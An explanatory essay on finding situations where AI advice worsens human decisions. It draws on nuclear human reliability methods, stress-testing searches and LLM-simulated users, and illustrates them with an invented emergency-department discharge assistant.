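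These results are strong evidence that particular conditions can make trained crews fail, but weaker evidence of how often crews would damage a real reactor. *Assessment of HRA Method Predictions against Operating Crew Performance* (2016) explains that the tasks often had stricter success criteria than an ordinary risk analysis would use, and that many crews that missed a criterion completed the task later. All seven crews that were late with feed and bleed started it soon enough to prevent core damage. The crews were also smaller than usual and used computer screens instead of the panels in their own control rooms.

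### How far apart were the predictions?

The analysts' estimates for the same action varied widely. Even without the highest and lowest for each action, they differed by a factor of about ten in the feedwater accident and up to about a hundred in the tube accident. No method was consistently the most pessimistic or optimistic, and none consistently outperformed the others.

As a group, the teams usually recognized which actions would be hardest, but many underestimated how hard they would be. One team estimated a 2.5% probability of failure for the relief valve with the misleading indicator, but all seven crews failed. Another estimated 2% for isolating the steam generator in the harder version, where half the crews failed. Crews kept interpreting readings and making decisions as they worked through the procedures, but both teams had assumed that a crew following the right procedure had nothing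 left to diagnose.

Many teams made the opposite mistake about the crews that were late with feed and bleed. They assumed that a crew that had failed once was more likely to fail again, although the situation had become easier to understand. By then, the trend display showed suspiciously flat lines for the stuck gauges, and the crew no longer had to divide its attention between cooling the core and restoring the feedwater.

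With so few crews, the experiment could test high failure probabilities much better than low ones. For the feedwater accident, the researchers started from a deliberately vague assumption about the failure probability and updated it with the results. After k failures in n runs, the average estimate is

(k + 0.5) ÷ (n + 1)

For seven failures in ten runs, the average estimated failure probability is 0.68, and the top of the 90% uncertainty range is only about twice the bottom. For no failures in ten runs, the average is about 0.05, but the range is 0.0002 to 0.17. The experiment could therefore reveal a serious underestimate for a hard task, but it couldn't show whether crews would fail at an easy task once in a hundred tries or once in a thousand.

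### Better stories than numbers

For this reason, the assessors gave more weight to the analysts' explanations than to their probabilities. Teams that focused on how and why a crew might fail gave richer accounts of the crews' difficulties than teams that mainly rated a list of performance-shaping factors. These accounts often matched what happened, but they didn't reliably lead to better probabilities.

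The ATHEANA team identified many of the conditions that gave crews trouble, and its descriptions of the harder actions matched the observations well. It did less well on easy actions, where the context provided little useful information. Its probabilities for the tube accident mostly matched the observations poorly. Its probabilities for the feedwater accident matched very closely, but by then the team had seen the first round's results and adjusted its expectations of these crews. It also had a former trainer who could recall roughly how often crews had made similar mistakes in training. The assessors doubted that a different panel of experts would have produced the same numbers.

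The CESA team used CESA-Q, the part of the method that turns a situation into a probability. With it, the team identified most of the main difficulties but didn't always give them enough weight in the tube accident. CESA-Q was still under development. The institute had designed it for wrong actions and had to adapt it to tasks that crews could fail by doing nothing or acting too slowly. It also didn't explicitly cover mistakes in carrying out a correct decision.

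The assessors rated the MERMOS team's explanations moderately good to good. The team's stories included many of the conditions the crews struggled with and described how those conditions combined. Most of its probabilities were consistent with the results, but they differed too little between easy and hard tasks. An outside reviewer would also have had trouble checking the judgments behind them.

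Expert users applied all three methods. The ATHEANA team included two of that method's developers, the institute's team had developed CESA-Q, and Électricité de France supplied the MERMOS team. Analysts who learned one of these methods from its manual might well do worse.

The quality of the analysis seems to have mattered more than the choice of method. Bye (2018) reports in *Informing HRA by Empirical Data* that teams who didn't examine a scenario properly failed to identify where crews would have trouble, whichever method they used to calculate probabilities. Even with recordings of the crews, the Halden researchers could seldom blame a failure on one factor. For example, a poor procedure might have done no harm if the crew had been better trained. The researchers often couldn't observe the effect of time pressure because they hadn't varied it separately. Finding out which part of a harmful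 context does the damage requires changing one or two conditions and holding the others fixed.

### Two teams, one method

The study provided little evidence about differences between analysts, because nearly every method had only one team. The exception was SPAR-H, a simple method in which analysts start with a standard failure probability and multiply it by factors that reflect the conditions. Two teams used it, one from the NRC and the other from Idaho National Laboratory.

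The NRC team treated most tasks as carrying out an action, for which SPAR-H's starting error probability is 0.001. In the feedwater accident, the Idaho team decided that every task also involved diagnosis, which starts at 0.01. The NRC team counted the misleading instruments as complexity, while the Idaho team counted them as a fault in the controls and displays, which can raise the error probability much more. The NRC team's predictions for the hardest tasks were too optimistic, and the Idaho team's were not. Yet the assessor thought the NRC team had followed the manual correctly.

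A later study, *The U.S. HRA Empirical Study* (Forester, Liao and colleagues, 2016), had several teams apply each method and compared the teams' predictions with the performance of crews in a plant's training simulator. Because several teams used each method, the study could separate the effects of the analysts from those of the methods. It identified parts of the methods that analysts tend to apply differently, with different results, and otherwise largely confirmed the earlier findings. Only four crews took part, so the study is more informative about the analysts than about the crews.

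Disagreement between teams is a serious problem for someone who needs one reliable probability. It matters less in a search, because two teams that think of different dangerous situations can combine their lists and test them all.

### The studies hardly tested the search

In both studies, the organizers chose the accidents and the actions in advance and invented most of the traps. In one of the American scenarios, a pump showed full flow while its water escaped through a valve that someone had left open, and the control room had no indicator for the valve. The analysts had to predict how crews would cope with such a situation, which is easier than coming up with the situation themselves.

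According to NRC's report, the experiment did not fully test ATHEANA's search for deviations, because the ATHEANA team couldn't question operations experts from the plant, as a full search requires. The team still suggested some ways the scenarios could develop after they began, and some of these matched what crews did. The team also described several routes to failure that no crew took. With 14 crews, nobody can tell whether those routes were false alarms or just rare.

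The results therefore show that good analysts can often explain how a known situation will mislead people, but not what share of the misleading situations they would find by themselves. To measure that, researchers would have to let analysts propose situations, then test crews in those situations and in a comparison set chosen some other way. The early ATHEANA trial with its two traps came closer to this design but involved only one crew.

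CESA's pilots show that analysts can find plausible situations by starting from actions, but not how many situations they miss.

### Is the search worth the effort?

In June 1998, four experts in human reliability and risk analysis reviewed a draft of ATHEANA at a two-day meeting in Seattle and raised concerns about the resources it required. The method's developers, Forester, Ramey-Smith and colleagues, published the main comments with their replies in *Discussion of Comments from a Peer Review of A Technique for Human Event Analysis*.

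The reviewers thought ATHEANA was a significant advance, and one knew of no other published method that dealt so extensively with errors of commission. But they also called it "very cumbersome and presumably very costly" and too dependent on experts. One argued that the method works because a diverse and experienced team makes a broad analysis, but that few organizations would pay for such a team without a clear benefit. Another doubted that a power company would go to so much trouble just for a description of what could go wrong.

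The developers agreed that a careful search would take significant resources. They thought software, a better way to choose which accidents to study, and a short reference guide could make it manageable. They argued that a plant would benefit from understanding its operators' weaknesses even if its calculated risk hardly changed. They wrote that it was still unclear whether the search would uncover many errors that greatly increased the calculated risk.

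The reviewers also expected different users to get different results, partly because the method depended so much on brainstorming and expert judgment. The developers accepted that analysts needed more guidance, but rejected a suggestion to publish tables showing how much each factor changes the chance of error, because they thought the factors mattered in combination. The Halden researchers had trouble isolating causes, which supports the developers on this point.

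One reviewer had a more worrying comment, expecting some of the most important errors to arise from subtle interactions between conditions that even the right team with plenty of time would find very hard to imagine. The developers had no real answer, and it is hard to think of one.

The NRC's Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards also had mixed views of ATHEANA. In its letter on the revised method, *NUREG-1624, Revision 1* (1999), the committee praised the focus on the situation instead of "human error" and judged that the descriptive part was achieving its purpose, but found the guidance on probabilities much too general. It worried that the effort required would stop analysts from trying the method, and asked for a screening process to identify the few actions that needed a full search. A worked example about a fire didn't convince the committee that ATHEANA gave better results than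 simpler methods.

The shorter 2007 procedure, which advised starting with a simpler analysis, partly met these objections, but it hasn't made such searches routine. In a 2017 survey by He and colleagues, 17 nuclear organizations answered a question about wrong actions taken after an accident begins. Only four explicitly included the actions and their consequences in their risk models. Another seven allowed for the actions in their error probabilities, but it was unclear whether they traced the consequences, and six left the actions out. Cost is probably not the only reason searches aren't routine, since many of the regulations and standards He and colleagues reviewed didn't require one.

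Analysts can reduce the work of searching by narrowing where they look. In a British method developed for EDF Energy and described by He and colleagues, analysts look for complex wrong actions only where an operator has to make a decision. A trial on one new safety case found errors without using much staff time. However, analysts may overlook a decision because they mistake it for a routine step, as several of the Halden teams did.

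Analysts can also save effort by leaving out the probabilities. One of ATHEANA's reviewers suggested that its search might be more useful as a separate, simpler tool for inventing scenarios and improving training. SPAR-H's manual already recommends ATHEANA's search for understanding complicated situations, so an analyst can explore a scenario with ATHEANA and estimate the probability with SPAR-H. Evaluators of AI assistance could replace the estimate with an experiment, because they can put many people through the same decision.

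### What IDHEAS changes

Because of the Halden results, the NRC decided to combine the strengths of several methods. It worked with the Electric Power Research Institute, an American industry research body, to develop the Integrated Decision-tree Human Event Analysis System (IDHEAS). The new method was meant to keep the detailed accounts of how crews could fail and give analysts a more structured way to turn them into probabilities.

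In the version for accidents at full power, analysts start by describing the scenario and what makes it difficult for the crew. This should keep them from rating a few general factors without understanding the accident. They then use decision trees to answer the same questions in the same order, which should reduce the differences between teams like the two that used SPAR-H.

IDHEAS mainly improves the analysis of a scenario once somebody has proposed it. ATHEANA's guide words and CESA's list of actions are still useful for finding scenarios to analyze. Without such a search, two IDHEAS teams could agree closely about the expected accident and both overlook the stuck gauge.

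## Can software find the harmful situations?

Analysts can only study the situations they think of. Software can sort through thousands of past cases or simulate thousands of new ones, so it might find a harmful situation that nobody suspected. But to tell whether a situation is harmful, it needs either records of what people decided or a model of how they decide.

### Searching past decisions

In *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023) built an algorithm to find the kinds of cases in which people wrongly relied on an AI or wrongly ignored it. They wanted to use these cases to teach people when to rely on the AI and when to ignore it.

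The algorithm needs four facts about each case: the information the AI had, the correct answer, what a person decided without the AI, and whether a person who could see the AI's answer used it. A separate model turns each case into a list of numbers, so that similar cases, such as two photographs of a highway at night, end up close together. The algorithm then picks out a group of neighboring cases and attaches a rule to it, either "use the AI" or "ignore the AI". It scores the group by

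gain = errors people made with the AI − errors they would make by following the rule

and keeps the group if the gain is large enough. It adds groups one at a time, so each new group deals with errors that the earlier ones left. In their tests, the researchers required each group to contain at least 1% of the cases.

The "ignore the AI" groups are the relevant ones for finding harmful contexts. People who follow that rule decide alone, so for a group of n cases in context c, the gain is −n × D(c). For the discharge assistant's misleading cases, the gain is avoiding the 165 errors that the assistant adds per 10,000 patients. This works only if people either adopt the AI's answer or decide exactly as they would have alone, and the nurse experiment gives some reason to doubt that they do.

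A doctor can't interpret a list of numbers, so a language model describes each group in words. It gets 15 cases from inside the group and five from outside, and writes a first description. The algorithm then finds the outside case that fits this description best and the inside case that fits it worst, and the language model writes a new description with these two cases added to its examples. In one example, the group consisted of empty highways at night. The first description didn't mention that the highways were empty, because the photo captions mentioned cars only when there were some. After two more rounds, the description included an uncongested road.

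The results are mixed. Using data from 25 people, the algorithm found ten groups of blurred street photographs, which the researchers turned into short lessons. New participants who took the lessons spotted traffic lights with 82.6% accuracy, compared with 77.2% for people who used the AI without lessons and 78.5% for people working alone. But the lessons also led people to use the AI's answer more often (in 25.5% of cases, up from 16.5%), so some of the improvement may have come from accepting more good advice. The lessons made no difference on multiple-choice questions.

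Mozannar and colleagues also simulated people and AIs with known weaknesses, such as an AI that did badly on highways, and tested whether the algorithm could find those weaknesses. It scored 0.02, 0.17 and 0.07 on three datasets, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is what chance would give. Other methods mostly did worse. A group that the algorithm finds can be useful even if its boundaries are wrong, but a tester shouldn't assume that its description marks the true limits of a harmful context.

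A hospital would also have trouble supplying the data. Once the discharge assistant is on every screen, nobody records what doctors would have decided without it. The hospital may never learn that a patient it sent home had a heart attack in another city. The algorithm can't connect harm with a night shift or a full waiting room unless someone recorded those with the case.

### Estimating how the effect varies

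If the hospital shows the recommendation for only a random half of patients, it no longer needs an unaided decision on every case. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) sets out a statistical framework for this design that can also estimate in which cases people should see the recommendation. In an experiment with a risk score for defendants awaiting trial, the recommendations did not make judges' cash bail decisions more accurate.

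Software can then look for kinds of cases in which the AI's effect differs from the average. One common technique splits the cases repeatedly, each time choosing the split that makes the effect differ most between the two parts. To guard against flukes, it estimates the effect in each final group from cases that weren't used to choose the splits.

Suppose the hospital does this for 10,000 patients. About 250 of the misleading cases would come with a recommendation and 250 without. If the software separated these cases from the rest, it would estimate the 33-point loss to within about 7 points. A context that covered one patient in 1,000 would give each group only five cases, and the margin of error would be more than 50 points. The method is good for finding unnoticed harms that are fairly common, but it would miss rare ones.

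It is hard to guess in advance which divisions will matter. In *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024) studied 140 radiologists on 15 chest X-ray tasks and found that years of experience, subspecialty and familiarity with AI tools did not reliably predict how AI assistance would affect a radiologist. Experience did help in the mammogram experiment, so it may matter more for resisting bad advice than for the overall effect.

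The software must also divide cases only by facts that the AI couldn't have changed. A hospital, for example, shouldn't divide cases by how long the doctor looked at the record, because the AI's recommendation may shorten that time. *Do People Follow AI Advice?* (2026), which reports an experiment on pension choices, describes this problem. Two of its subgroups depended on what participants said after seeing the advice, so the comparisons within them were no longer randomized. The differences between the experiment's subgroups were also generally small and imprecisely estimated.

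Hiding the advice on a random half of cases can still give a misleading comparison. According to *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025), the way researchers assign cases to judges can make the effect of advice look smaller than it is, because seeing advice on some cases may change how a judge handles others. A doctor who has learned from the assistant to worry less about mild symptoms may also worry less about them in patients whose recommendations are hidden. The doctor's decisions about those patients would then be a poor baseline for how doctors decide without the assistant.

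### Adaptive stress testing

Records contain only situations that have already happened. Engineers who test aircraft need to find failures before they occur in flight, so they search for them in a simulator.

*Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) describes such a search applied to ACAS X, a system that tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft gets too close. The researchers tested prototypes of ACAS X before regulators accepted it as a replacement for the older system, TCAS. Almost any system will fail if the other pilot behaves strangely enough, so they looked for the most probable sequence of events that ended in a near collision.

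At each second of a simulated flight, the search algorithm chooses a disturbance x, such as a turn by one of the pilots. The simulator has a probability for each disturbance, given the current state s of the aircraft. The aim is to

maximize p(x₀ | s₀) × p(x₁ | s₁) × p(x₂ | s₂) × …

on the condition that the flight ends in failure. The algorithm learns by trial and error from a score. At every step it receives the logarithm of the disturbance's probability, so an unlikely maneuver costs more than an ordinary one. If the flight ends in a near collision, it receives a large bonus. Otherwise, it loses points according to how far apart the aircraft stayed. This penalty matters a great deal, because it lets the algorithm learn from flights that almost failed.

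The researchers ran 2,000 simulated flights from each of 100 starting positions for two aircraft, and found near collisions from 18 of those positions. With three aircraft, they found near collisions from 25 of 100 positions. Random simulation with the same computing time found none in the two-aircraft encounters. In one near collision, the aircraft crossed in altitude after the system had told a pilot to climb but before the pilot had reacted, so the pilot started climbing from below the other aircraft. In another, the system told all three aircraft to climb, which did nothing to separate them. The developers already knew about that problem and were working on it.

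Engineers have since adapted the method to other machines. *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) reports that a neural network searched more efficiently than the original search algorithm and found failures that were more likely to occur. *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) describes how to use the method on maritime systems.

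### What changes when a person makes the mistake

The simulated pilots obeyed every instruction perfectly, five seconds after the first and three seconds after any that followed, so they never made a bad decision about one. The purpose of testing the discharge assistant is to study the person's decision, so a tester would have to replace most of the parts.

| Part of the search | Aircraft | Discharge assistant |
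| --- | --- | --- |
| Disturbances | Turns, climbs and descents | Unusual symptoms, missing notes, interruptions |
| Source of probabilities | Mostly radar records of real traffic | Hospital records, where they exist |
| Software in the simulator | The real prototype | The real assistant |
| Person | A pilot who always obeys after a delay | A doctor who may accept, check or reject the advice |
| Failure | Aircraft within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically | A wrong decision that the doctor would have got right alone |
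| Measure of a near miss | Closest distance between the aircraft | How close the doctor came to the wrong decision |

Lee and colleagues had already developed a way to search for this kind of comparative failure. They ran two simulators side by side with the same disturbances, one with ACAS X and the other with TCAS, and rewarded the algorithm when ACAS X failed and TCAS didn't. They kept the ten highest-scoring flights from each of 2,700 starting positions and found 28 near collisions that occurred only with ACAS X. When they swapped the two systems, they found 39 that occurred only with TCAS. A tester could put a doctor with the assistant in one simulator and the same doctor without it in the other.

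Doctors are less consistent than pilots who always obey, however. A simulated doctor might happen to slip in the run with the assistant and not in the run without it, and the search would report bad luck as harm. It would be better for the simulator to calculate the chance of an error both ways, so that the search could look for the context c with the largest value of

P(c) × [P(error in c with AI) − P(error in c without AI)]

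For the misleading cases, the result is again 165 added errors per 10,000 patients. The formula favors contexts that are both common and harmful, whereas the original method counts all failures as equally bad and searches for the most probable one.

Simulating the doctor is the hard part. Economists and decision theorists have proposed models of how good advice can lead to worse decisions, and a tester could build one into the simulator.

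*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) considers people who forget that they and the AI may be relying on the same evidence. Suppose a doctor has no initial leaning, and a normal heart tracing makes it 75% likely (odds of 3 to 1) that the patient can safely go home. The assistant has seen only the same tracing and reaches the same conclusion, so the odds should stay at 3 to 1. A doctor who treats the recommendation as new evidence will multiply 3 by 3 and get odds of 9 to 1, or 90%. If the doctor sends patients home only when this probability is at least 85%, the assistant has changed the decision without adding any information.

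*Does AI Help or Harm?* (2026) considers people who stop checking once they have advice. In its example, a treatment greatly helps severely ill patients, slightly helps low-risk ones and harms a third group. The AI identifies the severely ill perfectly, but the doctor then no longer finds it worth the effort to investigate the other patients, and the value of the treatment decisions falls by about 17.6%. In this example, the effort the doctor saves is worth more than that loss, though a patient might disagree.

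A search can find only the kinds of error that its simulated doctor can make. If the simulated doctor double-counts evidence, the search would find cases in which the doctor and the assistant had read the same test. It would miss errors that come from trusting the assistant because it was right all last week, unless the tester had simulated that too.

### Language models as users

A language model can simulate a user without anyone first writing down a theory of human error. *Uncovering Robustness Weaknesses in LLM Agents via Persona Evolution with Task-Integrity Constraints* (2026) varies the personalities of simulated users to expose weaknesses in AI agents, while keeping the task intact. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026) uses Claude Sonnet 5 to play a user with a personality and a hidden goal, who spends up to six turns probing a chatbot for behavior that could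 harm people. Both methods produce difficult conversations easily. But to find out whether AI assistance would make a person's decisions worse, a tester needs simulated users who make the mistakes people make.

By default, simulated users make too few mistakes. Chang and colleagues had GPT-4o play the user on some of their *ChatBench* questions, and it got far more questions right every time than real users did. Its accuracy on each question correlated at about 0.4 with that of real people using the same chatbot. The chatbot's accuracy without any user was a better predictor, with correlations of 0.49 for GPT-4o and 0.61 for the weaker Llama model.

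The researchers then trained the simulated user further on real conversations about 237 of the questions. On the remaining questions, the correlations rose to 0.63 and 0.65, and the simulated user's accuracy looked much more like that of real people. For the weaker chatbot, though, the result was only slightly better than testing the chatbot alone.

Simulated users also tend to be too helpful. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, asked 451 people to play airline and retail customers in 165 tasks, and had 31 language models play the same customers. The AI agent serving them succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% with simulated customers. People left out details, and 29% of their messages were short, compared with 1% of GPT-4o's. Many models supplied everything the agent needed at once. Simulated users that do this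 would hide one of the main problems in the experiment by Bean and colleagues, where real users often left out symptoms.

A simulated customer also can't lose interest and leave, as a real patient might. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (2026) points out that in the usual setup, the simulated user has to pursue the goal it was given.

These studies mostly concern what users type. There is less evidence about whether users believe the answer, which matters more for automation bias. *Can LLM User-Proxies Stand In for Humans in Reliance Measurement?* (Wang and Hu, 2026) compared language models with 50 people who saw the beginning of an AI's answer and decided whether to rely on it or look the answer up. People relied on confidently worded answers 83% to 90% of the time and on hesitant ones 6% to 15% of the time. One of the larger models ranked the conditions in much the same order as people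 did, so it reproduced the tendency to trust confident wording.

The models did badly on the smaller differences between subjects such as law and mathematics. The most accurate one was off by 8.3 percentage points on average, while someone who assumed no difference would have been off by only 4.6. Wang and Hu used older open models and a single human study, so newer models may do better.

*Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (2026) describes a more worrying error. In real conversations, people objected more when an assistant challenged something they had said. The main simulated user, a GPT model, showed this pattern much less. Its objections depended mainly on whether the assistant was wrong, and it even corrected the opinion it was supposed to hold. A doctor played by such a model would catch the assistant's mistakes because the model has the right answer, so the search would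 miss the cases in which real doctors are misled. Another GPT model and two Claude models behaved more like people. Telling the main model to limit its knowledge made it behave somewhat more like people too, but it still checked facts.

A more capable model won't necessarily fix this. Zhou and colleagues found that, outside the GPT series, better models were not reliably better at imitating users. This makes sense because a model that knows more medicine has more knowledge to ignore when it plays a confused patient.

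### Do simulations get the differences right?

A search for harmful situations compares doctors' accuracy with and without the assistant. It therefore doesn't matter much if simulated doctors are too accurate everywhere, as long as the assistant raises and lowers their accuracy in the same situations as it does for real doctors.

Simulations seem to be worse at finding harmful situations than at reproducing average behavior. *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (2026) cites replications of dozens of psychology experiments, in which GPT-4 reproduced 73% to 81% of the main effects but only 46% to 63% of the interactions. Testers are looking for interactions, in which one condition changes the effect of another, as when advice helps a rested doctor and harms a tired one. Simulations also produce effects not found in people. *This human study did not involve human subjects*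 (2026) reports that up to 83% of the effects that were not significant in people were significant in simulations, depending on the model.

Testers can't rely on simulated people just because they sound real. *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (2026) found only a weak relation between how realistic simulated responses looked and how accurately they reproduced an intervention's effect. Making the responses more realistic sometimes made the estimated effects less accurate.

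*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated users with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. The simulations overestimated agents' performance on moderately difficult tasks and underestimated it on hard ones, and agents failed in different ways with simulated users than with people. The simulations were least accurate for speakers of Indian English and African American Vernacular English. A hospital that relied on simulated users could overlook harm to the patients who have the most trouble making themselves understood.

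### Searching makes the errors worse

A search picks the situations that look worst, and a situation can look bad because it is harmful or because the model of the person is wrong about it. The harder the software searches, the more of these model errors it will find.

If the assistant has no effect in any of 1,000 situations, but a simulator's estimate for each is typically off by 10 points in a random direction, the assistant will appear to reduce accuracy by about 32 points in the worst-looking situation. That is nearly as large as the drop in the discharge assistant's misleading cases.

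This happened to Lee and colleagues. In some of their near collisions, one aircraft suddenly climbed or dived toward another just before they passed. An earlier warning about nearby traffic would probably have led real pilots to keep clear, but the simulator didn't include its effect. In others, the pilot first did the opposite of what the system instructed. The researchers could dismiss these cases because they knew how pilots fly. A tester may find it harder to dismiss a story about a tired doctor and a missing note, since almost any such story sounds plausible.

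Searches of real records are less exposed to this problem because the records contain decisions people actually made, but they also pick out patterns that arose by chance. *Selection-Aware Stress Testing for Interactive Agents* (2026) reports a search for conditions that make AI agents fail. The search used half the tasks to find patterns and reserved the other half to check them, but no pattern was stable enough to check. Any situation the software finds is therefore only a candidate until researchers have tested it with real people.

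### The case for cheap candidates

A list of possibly harmful situations can be useful even if most of them turn out to be harmless. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 situations are harmful, and that software flags eight of these along with 50 harmless ones. A tester who tried all 58 on real doctors would find a harmful situation about once in seven tries, instead of once in 100. Doctors' time is the main expense, so each harmful situation would be much cheaper to find. *MatrAIx* (2026), which offers 8.3 billion simulated personalities for testing products, similarly argues that simulated users don't have to be perfect to be useful. Zhou and colleagues recommend comparing AI agents broadly in simulation and then having people complete a smaller set of tasks, including easy and hard ones.

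This deals well with false alarms, but it doesn't help with harmful situations the software never flags. Those are the bigger worry when simulated users know too much and cooperate too readily. If the simulated doctors always notice when the assistant is wrong, the software may flag 50 harmless situations and none of the harmful ones. The tester would try all 50, find no harm, and conclude that the assistant was safe.

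Testers can first try the software on situations already known to mislead people. If simulated nurses aren't misled by the red bar that misled real ones, there is little point in testing them in new situations. The test cases should be unpublished if possible, because a language model's training data may include the famous experiments and how their participants behaved. Testers can also add situations that the software didn't suggest, including some that analysts produced with guide words. If real doctors do badly in those and simulated doctors don't, testers have learned what the simulation is missing.

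## How would a nuclear-style search be run on an AI-assisted decision?

A hospital that wanted to search with guide words and real doctors would have to assemble its own procedure, because there is no established one for AI assistance. It could take most of the steps from ATHEANA, start from an action as CESA does, and replace the experts' probability estimates with a randomized trial. The version below applies this approach to the invented discharge assistant and has not been tested.

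At least one person in the nuclear industry has advocated this idea. *Nuclear AI Wiki* (Hildebrandt, 2026) draws on six reports about AI agents in power plants, written at IFE, the Norwegian institute that hosts the Halden project. Its *ATHEANA* page treats wrong AI advice as a new kind of error-forcing context, because the advice can make the wrong action look correct. Analysts would ask what plant conditions could lead the AI to give wrong advice, how that advice would fit the operator's expectations, and why the operator might follow it. They could ask the same questions in an emergency department, with patients in place of plant conditions.

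### The error and the expected case

The analysts would ask whether doctors send home more patients who need admission when the assistant's recommendation is on the screen than when it isn't, because "Is the assistant safe?" is too vague to investigate. They would consider only adults whom the department could plausibly either admit or discharge.

The unsafe action is sending home a patient who needs admission. As in a nuclear plant, the unsafe action can happen in several ways. A doctor might never suspect a serious illness, might suspect one but drop the idea on seeing the AI's recommendation, or might discharge the patient before a test result comes back. The search doesn't cover the opposite error, admitting a patient who could go home, but the trial still has to count it because doctors could avoid the unsafe action by admitting everyone.

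In the nominal context, a 55-year-old man comes in with chest pain on a weekday afternoon. A nurse types in his symptoms and a doctor examines him. Two blood tests, three hours apart, show no damage to his heart. The assistant reads the record and displays a green "Safe to discharge" banner at the top of the screen. The doctor has already reached the same conclusion and sends him home.

The analysts should write down the assumptions in this story: that the record is complete, that the recommendation takes account of the latest results, and that the doctor has formed an opinion before reading it.

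Some of these may be wrong even on an ordinary day, and the hospital's written rules won't reveal that. In Human Reliability's *AI Agents and Human Performance*, the consultant Dominic Furniss recalls a project on automation in intensive care. Nurses there sometimes gave an urgent drug without a prescription when no doctor was available. The system could have let nurses record this and alerted a doctor, but the nurses didn't want managers to know because they expected a ban. A system based on the official rules might have delayed urgent treatment.

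Emergency doctors might similarly admit, in confidence, that they read the AI's banner while still in the corridor, before they see the patient. They would then know its recommendation before forming their own opinion. To learn about such habits, the analysts should promise not to report individuals and should watch some shifts themselves.

### Weaknesses of the staff, the assistant and the display

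Some weaknesses involve the staff. Doctors who have found the assistant right for months may stop opening the test results behind its recommendations. Junior doctors may never have seen a heart attack without chest pain. At night, one doctor covers the whole department and has to keep answering the phone.

Others come from the assistant. It learned from past records, in which a patient who went home and died in another city looks like a safe discharge. It can't read scanned letters. Unlike a stuck gauge, which can also mislead an operator, it writes a short justification for each recommendation, and the justification sounds just as convincing when the recommendation is wrong. Nuclear AI Wiki lists such fluent but unfounded reasoning among the dangers of AI advice in a control room.

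The display adds more weaknesses. The banner fills the top of the screen, while the doctor has to click to see the test results. The banner also looks the same whether the assistant had a full record or a partial one, and whether or not a test is still pending.

*AI-Assisted Safety Assessment* (Stein, 2026) is mainly about nuclear regulators who use AI to review safety documents, but it describes two habits that doctors could easily share. People assume nothing is wrong when a system doesn't flag a problem, and they look for fewer explanations once a system has suggested one. Stein also gives a reason not to rely on interviews to identify people with these habits. Pilots in one research program had said they wouldn't shut down an engine because of a false automated alert, but they did when it appeared in a simulator.

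### Applying the guide words

The analysts now apply guide words to the patient's course, the assistant's advice and the staffing, and look for deviations that expose these weaknesses.

| Applied to | Guide word | Scenario | Weakness it exposes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Patient's course | Less | An 81-year-old with a heart attack only feels tired and slightly sick | Few junior doctors have seen this, and the assistant learned from records that missed it |
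| Patient's course | Early | A patient arrives so soon after the pain starts that the first blood test is still normal | The banner doesn't show that a second test is due |
| Patient's course | Reversed | The ambulance crew's painkiller makes a dangerous stomach pain fade before the nurse asks about it | The assistant knows only what is in the record |
| Advice | No, not | The assistant doesn't mention that a patient with a head injury takes a blood thinner | The only mention is in a scanned letter |
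| Advice | Part of | A patient has chest pain and has also fainted, but the assistant assesses only the pain | The banner seems to cover the whole patient |
| Advice | Late | The banner stays green for ten minutes after a worrying result arrives | Doctors have stopped opening the results |
| Staffing | Less | One doctor has six patients waiting at four in the morning | Checking takes time the doctor doesn't have |
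| Staffing | In addition | The shift changes while a patient waits for a second blood test | The next doctor sees the banner before the patient |

Many combinations lead nowhere. "More" applied to the symptoms gives a patient so obviously ill that nobody would consider sending them home.

Two deviations can be worse together than either is alone. If a patient's first blood test came too early, the doctor who ordered it probably remembers that a second one is due. After a shift change, the new doctor may not know this, and sees a normal result, a green banner and a patient getting ready to leave. If the first test comes too early for 1% of patients, and the shift changes during a fifth of their waits, both happen to 20 patients in 10,000.

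A language model could help draft such scenarios. *From Checklists to Chatbots* tested language models on human reliability analysis and found them promising for generating scenarios. But expert reviewers found that the models mixed up concepts from different methods, skipped formal steps of the task analysis and did a poor job of identifying the human errors to study. The analysts should therefore write their own list of scenarios before they look at the model's.

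### Starting from "safe to discharge"

As in CESA, the search now goes from the action to the situations in which it would be unsafe. The assistant has only two possible recommendations, and only "safe to discharge" can encourage the unsafe action. The analysts therefore look for patients for whom this advice would be wrong but seem right.

Someone who is bleeding internally usually has a fast pulse. Certain heart drugs keep the pulse slow, so a patient who takes one can lose a lot of blood with a pulse of 80. Another patient's blood pressure has just dropped by a third, from its usual 180 to 120. Both readings look healthy to anyone who compares them with the average patient's. Starting from the reassuring advice leads directly to these scenarios, which guide words might have reached eventually.

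The hospital can also search its records from before it installed the assistant. It runs the assistant on the old cases and picks out those in which the assistant would have wrongly recommended discharge. Cases in which the doctor correctly admitted the patient are more useful to study, because the assistant could have talked the doctor out of a correct decision. Cases in which the patient went home and came back seriously ill are less useful, since the doctor had already made the mistake without the assistant.

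### Which scenarios to keep

The two searches have produced ten scenarios. The analysts ask how often each would occur, how badly it could hurt the patient, and whether anyone would notice the mistake in time. The figures in the table are invented, but a hospital could estimate most of them from its records.

| Scenario | Patients per 10,000 | Possible harm | Chance of catching the mistake | Decision |
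| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Serious illness with vague symptoms | 250 | Death | Low | Test |
| First blood test too early | 100 | Death | Low after discharge | Test |
| Pulse slowed by a heart drug | 70 | Death | Low | Test |
| Blood pressure normal only for other people | 30 | Death | Low | Test with the slowed pulse |
| Blood thinner in a scanned letter | 50 | Death | Low | Test |
| Pain hidden by a painkiller | 10 | Death | Good, because the pain returns during the wait | Drop |
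| Fainting left out of the assessment | 40 | Serious injury | Good, because the nurse asks about falls before discharge | Drop |
| Banner green after a worrying result | 5 | Death | Good, because the laboratory phones the doctor | Drop, but repair the software |
| One doctor at night | Any patient | Varies | Low | Use as a condition in the trial |
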